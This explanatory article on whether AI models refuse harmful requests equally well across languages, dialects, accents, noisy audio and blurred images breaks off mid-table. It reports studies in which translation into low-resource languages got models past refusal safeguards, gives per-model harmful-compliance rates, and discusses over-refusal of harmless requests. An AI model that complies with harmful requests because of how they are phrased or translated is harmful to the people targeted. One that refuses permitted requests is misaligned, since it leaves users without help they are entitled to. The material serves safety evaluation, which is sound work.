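# Safety behaviour of AI models across languages, dialects, accents, audio quality and image quality

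## What does it mean for a model to behave equally safely on every kind of input?

Developers train the AI models behind chat and voice assistants to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a crime, and to answer the rest. They test this behaviour mostly on clean, standard written English. But many users write in another language or a dialect, and many others speak, sometimes over a bad line, or send a photograph taken in poor light. A request's input condition is the form it arrives in, as distinct from its content. Research on safety across input conditions tests whether a model still refuses and answers the right requests when only that form changes.

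Suppose one person asks a model what to do because their dog has eaten rat poison, and another asks how to poison a neighbour's dog without getting caught. Either request could be typed in standard English, in a dialect such as African American English, or in Zulu, a low-resource language (one with little text or speech available for training). It could also be spoken over a telephone, or typed and sent with a blurred photograph of the poison packet. Ideally, the model helps the first person and refuses to help the second in all five cases.

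*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe audio model as one that recognises harmful requests and deals with them "independent of acoustic realization", that is, however they sound. The same standard also applies naturally to languages and images. If two messages mean the same thing, the model should answer both or refuse both.

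Equal behaviour is not enough, though. A model that helped the poisoner in every language would behave equally, and so would one that turned the dog's owner away in every language. The model's decision also has to be correct, and its response to typed English is not always the correct one. In *VoxSafeBench*, a set of safety, fairness and privacy tests for voice, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of openly harmful requests typed in English, fewer than the 92.1% it refused in clean audio.

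### How models learn to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. At that stage, it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. It learns to refuse in later training, when developers fine-tune it (adjust its internal numbers further) on example conversations in which an assistant helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Usually they then have the model produce answers, score them using human raters or another model that applies a written policy, and adjust the model towards the answers that score well.

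Through this procedure, the model learns from examples a tendency to refuse harmful requests, rather than an explicit rule. Developers therefore have to test whether the tendency extends to kinds of input that were rare among the examples. Few developers publish such tests for speech. *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation of 38 models that accept spoken instructions and found safety evaluations with named languages for only 11. Three of the 38 had results for any language besides English.

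What counts as a refusal has also become broader. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says that a model should refuse outright when a user states an illicit purpose. In most other restricted cases, the model should preferably give a "safe completion", in which it briefly explains what it cannot provide and then gives whatever help is permissible. OpenAI has trained its models towards safe completions since GPT-5. A judge, meaning the person or model that labels each answer in a test, must therefore check whether the answer withholds the harmful help, not just whether it contains the word "sorry".

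### Three kinds of failure

Unsafe compliance means helping with a harmful request that the model should refuse, such as by giving the poisoner instructions. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, as when the model gives the dog's owner no advice because the message contains the word "poison". An answer is safe by accident when it is harmless only because the model misunderstood a harmful request. For example, on a crackling line, the model might mistake the poisoner's question for one about dog food and recommend a brand.

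The last category comes from work on images. In *MSTS*, Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) wrote test requests that are dangerous only when text and picture are combined, such as a question about whether to drink something, shown with a photograph of bleach. They separated answers that recognise the danger ("safe by design") from answers that miss it but do no harm ("safe by accident"), because a model that is safe only because it misunderstands may become unsafe once its understanding improves slightly. The results cover models from August 2024 and are now out of date, but they illustrate the point. Salesforce's xGen-MM had both the most unsafe answers (14.0%) and the most answers that were safe by accident (54.0%).

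The distinction can change which model looks best. Savoldi and colleagues had volunteers record harmful and stereotyping requests in five European languages, then used a model to label separately whether each answer was harmful and whether it addressed the actual request. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate of the eight models tested, 1.1%, against 3.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. But 9.9% of GPT-realtime-2's answers were safe by accident, compared with 1.3% of Qwen3-Omni's. Another 3.2% and 7.5%, respectively, fell into a grey area that the study calls controversial. In the remaining answers, the model understood the request and discouraged it. Qwen3-Omni did this more often, in 87.8% of its answers against 85.8% for GPT-realtime-2. Which ranking to prefer depends on whether one expects the misunderstandings to last.

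Researchers agree more on the idea behind this category than on which answers belong in it. Röttger and colleagues count a clarifying question as safe by accident if the model shows no sign of having noticed a danger, whereas Savoldi's team labels clarifying questions without a substantive reply as controversial. Treating them as a kind of failure made sense in *MSTS*, where every photograph was simple and clear and a model had no good reason to ask. If the photographs had been blurred, the same question might have been the best answer available. A judge who does not know how much information the model had will get such cases wrong.

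Neither test can detect over-refusal, because both contain only requests that a model should not go along with. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Detecting over-refusal requires harmless requests sent under the same input conditions. With both kinds of request, evaluators can also measure separation (how well refusals distinguish harmful from harmless requests) independently of the refusal threshold (how readily the model refuses overall).

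### What a transcript keeps

A dialect has its own grammar and vocabulary, so it can reach a model through written text, while an accent is a way of pronouncing a language and reaches a model only through audio. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

| Input condition | What varies | What an accurate transcript keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Vocabulary and grammar as a whole | All of it, including any code-switching (mixing languages within one utterance) |
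| Dialect | Some of the grammar and vocabulary of one language | The grammar and vocabulary, unless the transcriber tidies them into the standard form |
| Accent | Pronunciation | Nothing |
| Channel | The equipment and transmission between user and model, such as a microphone or the codec that compresses a telephone call | Nothing |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the transcript being accurate. When Wang and colleagues prepared the synthetic speech for *VoxSafeBench*, they transcribed every clip automatically and discarded those with more than 5% of the words wrong. That removed 6.8% of the clips in Indian English and 9.2% of those in African English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across the varieties of Chinese. For these speakers, an accent leaves a trace in the text as wrong words. The filter is sensible for their purpose, but it also removes the clips on which a transcription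 error might have altered a refusal. The channel can leave traces too, since transcription software sometimes invents words from noise or silence. OpenAI reports that one of its newer transcription models did this about 90% less often than Whisper v2 on clips of background noise and pauses.

Whether a transcript exists depends on how the developer built the system. In a transcription pipeline, one program turns speech into text and passes the text to a language model, which never receives the sound. A speech model takes the audio directly. ChatGPT offered both in 2025, as "standard" and "advanced" voice. Brückner (2026), in *What does it mean for a speech-to-speech model to understand a caller?*, reports that OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1, a speech model that can listen and speak at the same time, to outside developers in September 2026.

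As Aloufi and colleagues point out, a pipeline benefits from the mature safety training and testing of text models, but it accumulates transcription errors and loses tone, accent and emotion. If two callers with different accents say the same words and the transcriber gets both right, the language model receives identical text and cannot treat them differently because of their accents. A speech model could, because the accent is part of its input.

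Speech models may make less use of the sound than one would expect. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, starts from a condition borrowed from information theory. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the correct answer to the task. If

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0,

then anyone who already has the transcript learns almost nothing more about the correct answer from the recording. On such tasks, the hypothesis goes, a speech model and a pipeline built on the same language model should give the same answers, mistakes included. The insistence on the same language model is important, since otherwise a difference in reasoning could pass for a difference in listening.

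Billa compared three speech models with pipelines matched in this way. One of them, Ultravox, came close to the prediction. When sorting news stories by topic, its agreement with its pipeline was 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. They also shared mishearings, such as a question in which both turned "a mountie" into "Amante", lost the clue pointing to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto. Qwen2-Audio fitted the prediction much less well, with agreement of only 0.54 when judging whether a film review was positive.

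None of these tasks involved refusal. But the words alone convey the poisoner's purpose, so on Billa's account a speech model like Ultravox should refuse the spoken request whenever its matched pipeline does. If it refuses the request in one accent and helps in another, either it has misheard some words or the sound itself has influenced the decision.

### When a difference is right

The ideal so far assumes that the same meaning gets through in every condition. When some of it is lost, as often happens, a model should behave differently. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec gives two examples involving a blurry video feed. If a user asks for a nearby Italian restaurant, the model should list restaurants without mentioning the picture. If a user points the camera at a dog and asks its breed, the model should say that the picture is too blurred to tell and that the user could ask again on a better connection.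 Guessing a breed counts as a violation. In October 2026 OpenAI replaced this version with guidance organised around five values, set out in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the style rules are gone, so the examples may no longer be in force. The reasoning still holds for the poisoned dog. "Keep the dog away from the rest and ring a vet now" is good advice whatever the photograph looks like. If the next step depends on the active ingredient and the label is unreadable, the model should ask for the name.

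Sound can also add evidence that typed text lacks. *VoxSafeBench* includes requests that are fine from an adult, such as how to drill holes in a wall, spoken in a child's voice. The desired answer takes the child's age into account and recommends adult supervision. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio wrongly treated the child's voice like an adult's, answering every one of these requests directly even though it had a standing reminder that the right answer might depend on who was speaking. When Wang and colleagues gave three text models the requests in writing with the note "The speaker is a child", the safest model took the note into account in 92.5% of its answers. In another part of the benchmark, two job candidates with identical qualifications differ only in how they sound, for instance in accent, and the only fair answer is to prefer neither.

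Researchers who study fairness between social groups have faced the same problem. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that a model that ignored group differences could pass 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, even though some differences matter (the US compulsory draft, for example, applies only to men). Each of their eight tests therefore has 1,000 questions where the groups call for different answers and 1,000 where they do not. One score is the share of questions in the first set on which the model picks the right group, and a second measures whether it distinguishes groups only when it should. Without the second score, a model that distinguished groups on every question could do well. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) likewise describes equal treatment and attention to relevant differences as complementary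 parts of unbiased behaviour.

Accents fit this pattern. When a language learner asks a speech model whether her vowels sound American, the model has to consider her accent to answer. But her accent has no bearing on whether she should get help with her dog. Ideally, then, a model makes the same decision when the evidence is the same, though its wording can differ. A dog owner who writes in Zulu may well live in South Africa, so a Zulu reply that suggests looking for a South African emergency vet is better than a literal translation of the English reply.

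Language is a harder case when the law differs from place to place. Savoldi and colleagues class some answers about weapons as controversial because the use discussed is legal in some jurisdictions and illegal in others. The language of such a request is weak evidence of where the user lives, and so perhaps of the right decision, since a language like French is official in more than twenty countries. A model that needs to know the country would do better to ask than to infer it from the language.

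## How can a change in refusal be told apart from a failure to understand?

Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in typed standard English but only 80% of the same requests in a dialect. It may be less cautious in the dialect. It may also have failed to recognise some of the requests as harmful, or misread them and answered a different question. Any of these could explain the drop, and each needs a different remedy.

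The usual figure in this research, the attack success rate, has the same problem. It is the share of harmful requests for which the judge decides that the model gave in, so it also depends on how hard the requests are and how many tries each one gets. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on comparisons of unlike rates, or on measurements that do not capture what they are supposed to.

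### Separation and threshold

Evaluators who also send harmless requests can use signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell two kinds of stimulus apart. In this theory, each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and the model refuses when that evidence exceeds a threshold. Harmful requests usually give more evidence than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap, so any threshold leads to some mistakes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to a model's decisions about when to act, defines d′ as the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread, and c as the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint.

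Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. A model that refuses both kinds of request equally often has a separation of 0, whether it refuses nearly everything or nearly nothing.

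Here is an invented example with three input conditions.

| Input condition | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed standard English | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Dialect | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Noisy line | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |

For the dialect, z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.05) is −1.645. Their difference is 2.49, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, is 0.40.

Refusals of harmful requests fall by ten percentage points both in the dialect and on the noisy line. In the dialect, the model also refuses fewer harmless requests and distinguishes the two kinds almost as well as before, so its threshold for refusing has risen. On the noisy line, it refuses more harmless requests because it is worse at telling them from harmful ones.

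A developer could fix the dialect case by making the model refuse more readily. To bring H back to 0.90 with a d′ of 2.49, the model would have to refuse about 11% of harmless requests, only slightly more than in standard English. On the noisy line, the same fix would raise that figure to 34%. Clearer audio, a better transcriber, or a model that asks callers to repeat themselves would serve those callers better.

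Developers can move the threshold fairly easily by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions they place before the user's message. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt. The average threshold (c) ranged from 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing unsafe requests to 0.553 with prompts that stressed direct answers, and all 13 models shifted in that direction. Average discriminability (d′) stayed between 2.25 and 2.46. The result is less certain for the three leading commercial models, which received only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt.

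A change of language can affect how a model handles unsafe requests, safe requests or both. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compares two small models from 2024 in English and 11 other languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5-7B refused about as many unsafe requests in every language, but its refusals of safe ones rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. If H, its refusal rate for unsafe requests, stayed exactly constant, d′ fell by 0.4 to 0.8. An evaluator who sent only unsafe requests would have missed this change.

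Neither d′ nor c identifies a cause by itself. Suppose a dialect disguises the purpose of some harmful requests and changes nothing else. H might fall to 0.66 while F stays at 0.10, which gives a d′ of 1.69 and a c of 0.43. The model still requires as much evidence before it refuses, but c rises because it measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between harmless and harmful requests, and that midpoint has moved. When d′ falls a lot, a rise in c is therefore weak evidence that the model has become less cautious.

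In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave models requests that included a web address and recorded whether they agreed to fetch the page. Four commercial models agreed to about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but their agreement to harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. If declining to fetch counts as a refusal, these averages give a d′ of about 2.0 in English and 1.1 in Igbo, while c rises from about 0.7 to 1.1. Since the models treated harmless requests about the same in both languages, the likelier explanation is that they recognised fewer of the harmful ones in Igbo.

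The formulas also need care in small tests. If a model refuses every harmful request, z(H) is infinite, so evaluators usually add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth cite Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, for this correction. With it, z(H) is 1.98 for a model that refuses all of 20 harmful requests and 2.81 for one that refuses all of 200. Two input conditions with different numbers of requests can therefore differ in d′ even if the model behaves perfectly in both.

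Both formulas also assume that the two distributions are bell curves with the same spread. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that even an empty picture can shift c, and adds a check that does not need this assumption. Within each set of requests, the check compares how many the model newly refuses with how many it newly answers when the input condition changes. If both sets move towards refusal, or both towards answering, this is evidence for a moved threshold that does not depend on the shape of the distributions.

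### Does the answer address the request?

A low d′ shows that refusals have become less accurate, but not whether the model understood the request. When the model misheard the request about poisoning, it recommended dog food. A refusal rate counts that recommendation the same as poisoning instructions, because neither is a refusal. An attack success rate counts it the same as a refusal, because neither gives harmful help. To find answers that are safe by accident, the judge must also add a relevance label for whether the answer addresses the actual request.

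In the speech test by Savoldi and colleagues, relevance was easier to judge than safety. Agreement between human annotators, where 1 is perfect, was 0.95 on relevance and 0.65 on whether an answer was safe, controversial or unsafe. The judge model's agreement with the humans on relevance was 0.94.

Labelling answers that are safe only by accident can reveal a much larger difference between languages than the rate of unsafe answers shows. Röttger and colleagues tested MiniCPM-2.6, an open model from 2024, on a set of translated questions with pictures. It gave unsafe answers to 3.0% of the questions in English and to an average of 7.5% in ten other languages. The share of answers that were harmless only because the model had misunderstood rose from 5.0% in English to 47.8% in the other languages.

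Misunderstanding can also make a model look far more dangerous than it is. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small open models on harmful requests translated into low-resource languages. When they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, the success rate was 96.0%. When a judge model instead checked whether each answer refused and whether it was specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

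How the judge handles irrelevant answers also affects c. Suppose the model from the invented example misunderstands 15% of requests on a telephone line, gives irrelevant answers to those, and treats the rest the same way it treats typed English.

| How the judge treats irrelevant answers | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts them as refusals | 0.915 | 0.235 | 2.09 | −0.32 |
| Counts them as answers | 0.765 | 0.085 | 2.09 | 0.32 |
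| Sets them aside and reports them separately | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |

From the same answers, one evaluator would report that the telephone makes the model stricter and another that it makes the model more permissive. Both would be wrong, since the model's caution has not changed. This is a practical risk, because the judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) follows the rule in the top row. Setting irrelevant answers aside is better, provided that the evaluator also reports how many there were and compares only requests that the model understood in both conditions. Otherwise the harder requests may drop out of one condition and stay in the other.

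A bare refusal such as "I can't help with that" doesn't show whether the model understood the request, so some evaluators ask the model separately what the request means. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a test of assistants that see through a wearable camera, reports that a model called Baichuan refused to help with secretly filming someone but judged the request harmless when questioned. Together, the models in that test refused 50.2% of the harmful requests they understood and 24.4% of the others.

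Nawal and colleagues asked four small open models to summarise the aim of each harmful request, and also sorted harmless answers into refusals and unusable answers. The models summarised the aim correctly for 99.2% of requests in English but for only 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. In those languages they also gave fewer harmful answers once they had fetched the page (52.7%, against 64.3% in English), but refusals stayed near 25% of all answers while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. Leaving aside requests for copyrighted text, the rate of harmful answers barely changed where the models had understood the request (67.9% in English, 71.0% in the other languages) and fell where they had not (from 63.8% to 53.7%). A model sorted the answers and no human checked its labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the pattern is still hard to explain as caution. The larger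 and commercial models did not show this pattern, and their harmless answers were mostly genuine refusals in every language.

A model can give fewer unsafe answers in a low-resource language even when it understands the prompts. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that xAI's Grok models gave fewer unsafe answers in such languages than in English, and suspected that the models had misunderstood the prompts. They used another model to check for signs of misunderstanding, which appeared in only 2.2% of answers. Correcting for these answers changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point.

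### Counting only what was safe in English

Studies of translation often take the requests that a model refused in English and report how many it did not refuse in another language. This figure can show a gap between the languages where none exists.

Suppose a model is given 1,000 harmful requests in both English and Zulu, and each request has an independent 10% chance of getting an unsafe answer in each language.

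| | Safe in Zulu | Unsafe in Zulu | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Unsafe in English | 90 | 10 | 100 |

A model might answer 100 of 1,000 requests unsafely in English and also 100 in Zulu. If 90 of the 900 requests it answered safely in English get unsafe answers in Zulu, an evaluator who looks only at those 900 would report that translation "bypasses" the safeguards 10% of the time. Keeping only the requests that went well in English sets the English failure rate to zero, so any failure in Zulu looks like a drop in safety. The measure would still report a 10% bypass rate if the model were unsafe 20% of the time in English, and so clearly worse there than in Zulu.

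Testing more languages makes random variation look more like an effect of language. With ten other languages and the same 10% chance of an unsafe answer in each, about 65% of the requests that were safe in English would get an unsafe answer in at least one other language. Sending the English requests ten more times would produce the same 65%.

*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), by Welo Data, a company that provides data and evaluations for AI developers, reports that harmful prompts refused in English can often get past safeguards in translation. It is based on 210,000 model-prompt pairs. The company's *Global Security Blind Spots* makes a similar claim about simple translation in a study of 79 languages. That claim could be true even of a model that was equally safe in every language. Showing that safety is strongest in English, as the company also claims, requires the overall unsafe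 rate in each language, computed on all the requests and not just those refused in English.

Real models are less random than the one in the table, so the error is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 requests have a 50% chance of an unsafe answer in either language and the other 800 never get one. The unsafe rate is still 10% in both languages, and the measured bypass is now 5.6%. The measured bypass would fall to zero only if every request got the same verdict every time.

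Verdicts can vary between runs of the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, switched between refusal and compliance across five runs at temperature 0, which is meant to remove randomness from a model's answers. At temperature 1 the range was 12% to 24%. Some of these switches came from the judge rather than the model. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, 1.0% to 4.3% of verdicts changed between identical runs, but changes in one direction almost cancelled those in the other, so overall rates hardly changed. A measure that starts from English refusals counts changes in only one direction, so they cannot cancel out.

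An evaluator can check whether translation caused the unsafe answers by sending each English request a second time and counting how many of those refused at first now get an unsafe answer. In the hypothetical Zulu example, that figure would also be 10%, so translation would have added nothing. Collecting several answers per request in each language gives a better estimate. Zhang, Patel and colleagues collected ten and found that safety verdicts varied more from one answer to the next in low-resource languages than in English, so a single run is less reliable in those languages, where evaluators most expect a gap.

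The evaluator can also reverse the comparison and start with the requests that were safe in Zulu. In the table, 90 of those 900 (10%) were unsafe in English. This matches the count in the other direction, so neither language is safer; a real gap would make the two counts differ. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of models that can operate software tools, applies the same logic by counting models instead of requests. Of 30 models given identical scenarios and an instruction to act ethically, 14 committed more violations in Hindi than in English, 4 committed fewer and 12 committed the same number. Chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split, so the Hindi gap is probably real. The test did not find a reliable gap in every language or under every set of instructions.

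## Are models less safe in languages with little training data?

Two 2023 studies found that models were less safe in languages with little training data. For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University sent machine translations of harmful requests in 12 languages to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but with 79% in at least one low-resource language, such as Zulu. The rate for any single low-resource language was lower. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues introduced MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages. They found that models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) points out that this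 happened even when users were not trying to get around the safeguards, so people could lose protection just by writing in their own language.

It became the standard view that models are more vulnerable in languages with little training data. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, describes a consistent body of research supporting this view. Mustafa and Wu point to the same pattern in another test, S-Eval, where safety scores were 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili. But developers have since replaced the 2023 models, and two large studies from 2026 disagree about the newer ones.

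### Models that do worst in English

In May 2026, Zhang, Patel and colleagues sent the MultiJail requests to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran each model at up to four sampling settings, which control how random its answers are, for a total of 61 combinations of model and setting. For each combination, they collected ten answers to every request in each of ten languages, or 1.9 million answers in all. GPT-5.2 judged whether each answer was safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300 answers, its verdicts matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and another's 97% of the time.

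An unsafe rate mixes several causes, so the researchers borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. It separates how able the pupils are from how hard the questions are. Here the pupils are models, the questions are harmful requests, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability that model j answers request i safely in language L is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

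- θⱼ is the model's general level of safety.
- δⱼL is how much safer or less safe this model is in language L than its general level suggests.
- βᵢ is how hard the request is to answer safely in English.
- γL is how much harder language L makes every request, for every model.
- τᵢL is the extra difficulty of this particular request in language L, for instance because of a bad translation.
- αᵢ is how sharply the request distinguishes safer models from less safe ones.
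- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. σ(0) is 0.5, and large positive numbers give a probability close to 1.

In English, δ, γ and τ are set to 0. Suppose a model has a θ of 1 and a request has a β of 0 and an α of 1. The chance of a safe answer in English is σ(1), or 73%. If Swahili makes every request harder by 0.3 and this model is also 0.2 weaker in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. If the translation also hides what the request is for and adds a τ of 2, the chance falls to σ(−1.5), or 18%. More safety training in Swahili might fix the model's weakness, but only a better translation would make the request's purpose clear.

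The equation alone cannot split a drop in safety between γ and τ, because raising γ and lowering every τ by the same amount gives the same result. The researchers therefore picked 40 requests whose difficulty changed least between languages and held their τ close to 0. In simulations, this worked well when translation made some requests harder and others easier. When translation made half of all requests harder and none easier, 60% of the 40 were wrong picks, which is worse than choosing at random. The estimates of τ are therefore less certain than the study's main finding, which is visible in the raw rates.

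English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 of Anthropic's Claude. This count overstates the evidence, because the 16 Grok configurations are four models at four settings each, and the 4 DeepSeek configurations are a single model. Settings of the same model differed about a tenth as much in general safety as different models did. When the researchers kept one configuration per model, English came last for 6 of 16. With ten languages, English would come last for one or two of the 16 by chance if language made no difference. Six is clearly more than that, but four of the six are versions of Grok, which probably share much of their training.

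There is strong evidence that Grok models are less safe in English than in Javanese, Swahili or Bengali. They gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Versions that reason before answering were much safer than the others in both English and Bengali, but they also gave unsafe answers more often in English (10.0%) than in Bengali (6.8%).

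Misunderstanding explains very little of this difference. The researchers found signs of it in 4.0% of Grok's answers in Javanese, 1.8% in Swahili and 0.7% in Bengali. About 31% of Grok's Javanese answers would have to be misunderstandings to fully explain why it was less unsafe in Javanese than in English. The check counted any engagement with the content as understanding, even if it was mistaken, so it would have missed some subtler errors. The researchers also read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed help in English alongside short refusals in the low-resource language.

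The study cannot show whether Grok recognises harm better in Bengali or refuses more of everything there, because MultiJail has no set of harmless requests for comparison. GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 requests, all meant to be harmful, as benign or mostly harmless in their wording. One asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and refusing to answer it counts as safe. Models can over-refuse outside English, as Qwen2.5-7B did in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*.

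Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with requests from XSafety instead of MultiJail. They again found that English was the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok configurations in that group. The second result makes it less likely that the finding was due to MultiJail alone. It also shows that the choice of requests can affect which models appear less safe in English than in any other language.

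Across all the requests, automatic measures of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. Bad translations did produce some of the most extreme values of τ. In Bengali, for example, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car". Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, so a gap of this kind comes from a fault in the test.

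One result still supports the older concern that models are less safe in low-resource languages. After adjusting for each language's overall effect, 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder to answer safely than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. A model can therefore be safer on average in Javanese than in English but still fail in Javanese on some requests that it would refuse in English.

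### Seventy-nine languages

The study on the other side is by Fernando Migone, vice president of research at Welo Data, which has a commercial interest in multilingual testing. In the October 2026 version of the company's *Global Security Blind Spots*, he tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Depending on the model, an average of 21.9% to 44.4% of the requests it had answered safely in English drew an unsafe answer in translation.

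A rate that starts from safe English answers can show a gap where none exists, but these rates are high enough to support a more definite conclusion. Suppose a model answers a share s of all requests safely in English, and a share b of those get an unsafe answer in translation. Then at least b × s of all the requests are unsafe in translation, compared with 1 − s in English. The model must be less safe in translation whenever

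s > 1 / (1 + b).

At the lowest average, 21.9%, any model that answered more than 82% of the requests safely in English must have given more unsafe answers in translation. At the highest, 44.4%, the threshold is 69%. Most recent models probably exceed these thresholds on ordinary harmful requests. On MultiJail, every configuration outside the Grok family answered at least 88% of requests safely across all languages combined. Unless Migone's requests were much harder, at least some of his models gave more unsafe answers in translation.

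That conclusion depends on the judge correctly identifying unsafe answers. In many of these languages, machine translation sometimes produces garbled text, and a judge may misread the answer to a garbled request. Welo Data found that the risk was concentrated in certain language families, in roughly the same order for every model, but this order was confounded with translation quality. The study therefore does not establish that a given family is dangerous for models in general. The differences between models remained under every control for bad translation. This makes sense if the models received the same translations, because a garbled request more easily explains why all ten models fail than why only some do.

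The study's ranking of the models is much less reliable. Migone estimated the same bypass rate in three ways from the same set of answers, varying only how the English answers were taken into account. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method. A buyer could not use these figures to choose the safest of the ten models for users in Ethiopia, for example.

### Why the two studies disagree

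Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. Grok gave unsafe answers less often in Bengali (12.3%) than in English (22.0%), which a bypass rate would hide. But Grok's bypass rate in Bengali could not reach even 21.9%. These figures allow at most about 16%, and only if Grok had safely answered in English every request that it answered unsafely in Bengali.

The choice of languages probably matters more. Bengali, Swahili and Javanese are low-resource compared with English, but each has tens of millions of speakers, and Migone's list of 78 includes much lower-resource languages. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in seven African languages and found large differences even among those. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful help on 2% of translated requests in English, 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yoruba. Zhang's team also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, but Swahili was their only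 African language.

The effect of language also varies by model. *TukaBench* confirms that Grok is an exception. Averaged over three sets of requests, Grok-4 gave harmful help on 23.1% in English and 9.0% in African languages, and the newer Grok-4.3 on 17.9% and 11.6%. DeepSeek-3.2 showed the opposite pattern, giving harmful help on none of the 100 translated requests in English and on an average of 19% in the African languages. The DeepSeek model whose worst language on MultiJail was English had an unsafe rate of only about 3% overall, so a few requests could have determined which language ranked worst. Sound studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on whether they test mostly Grok models or leave them out.

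### Translated requests and local ones

Most multilingual tests, including MultiJail, translate requests first written in English for English-speaking users. This keeps the requests comparable across languages, but it may miss what people in other countries would ask. Native speakers in Zhang's study reviewed 30 well-translated MultiJail requests with extreme values of τ and found 12 that relied on a foreign concept, such as the US Social Security number, or that sounded less threatening or more formal in their language.

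Akinode and colleagues therefore compared three sets of requests. For the first, they translated 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a widely used English test, and kept the Western setting. For the second, they adapted the same 100 to African settings, for instance by replacing a general question about cheating in exams with one about Uganda's national exams. For the third, people in Nigeria wrote 343 new requests, which native speakers translated and adapted for each language. All three sets also exist in English.

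The table shows the share of requests for which a model gave harmful help. The figures for African languages are averages of the benchmark's per-language results.

| Model | Translated: English | Translated: African languages | Locally written: English | Locally written: African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 2.9% | 9.3% | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 19.8% | 12.2% |
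| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.0% | 7.6% | 19.2% | 13.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.0% | 32.1% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
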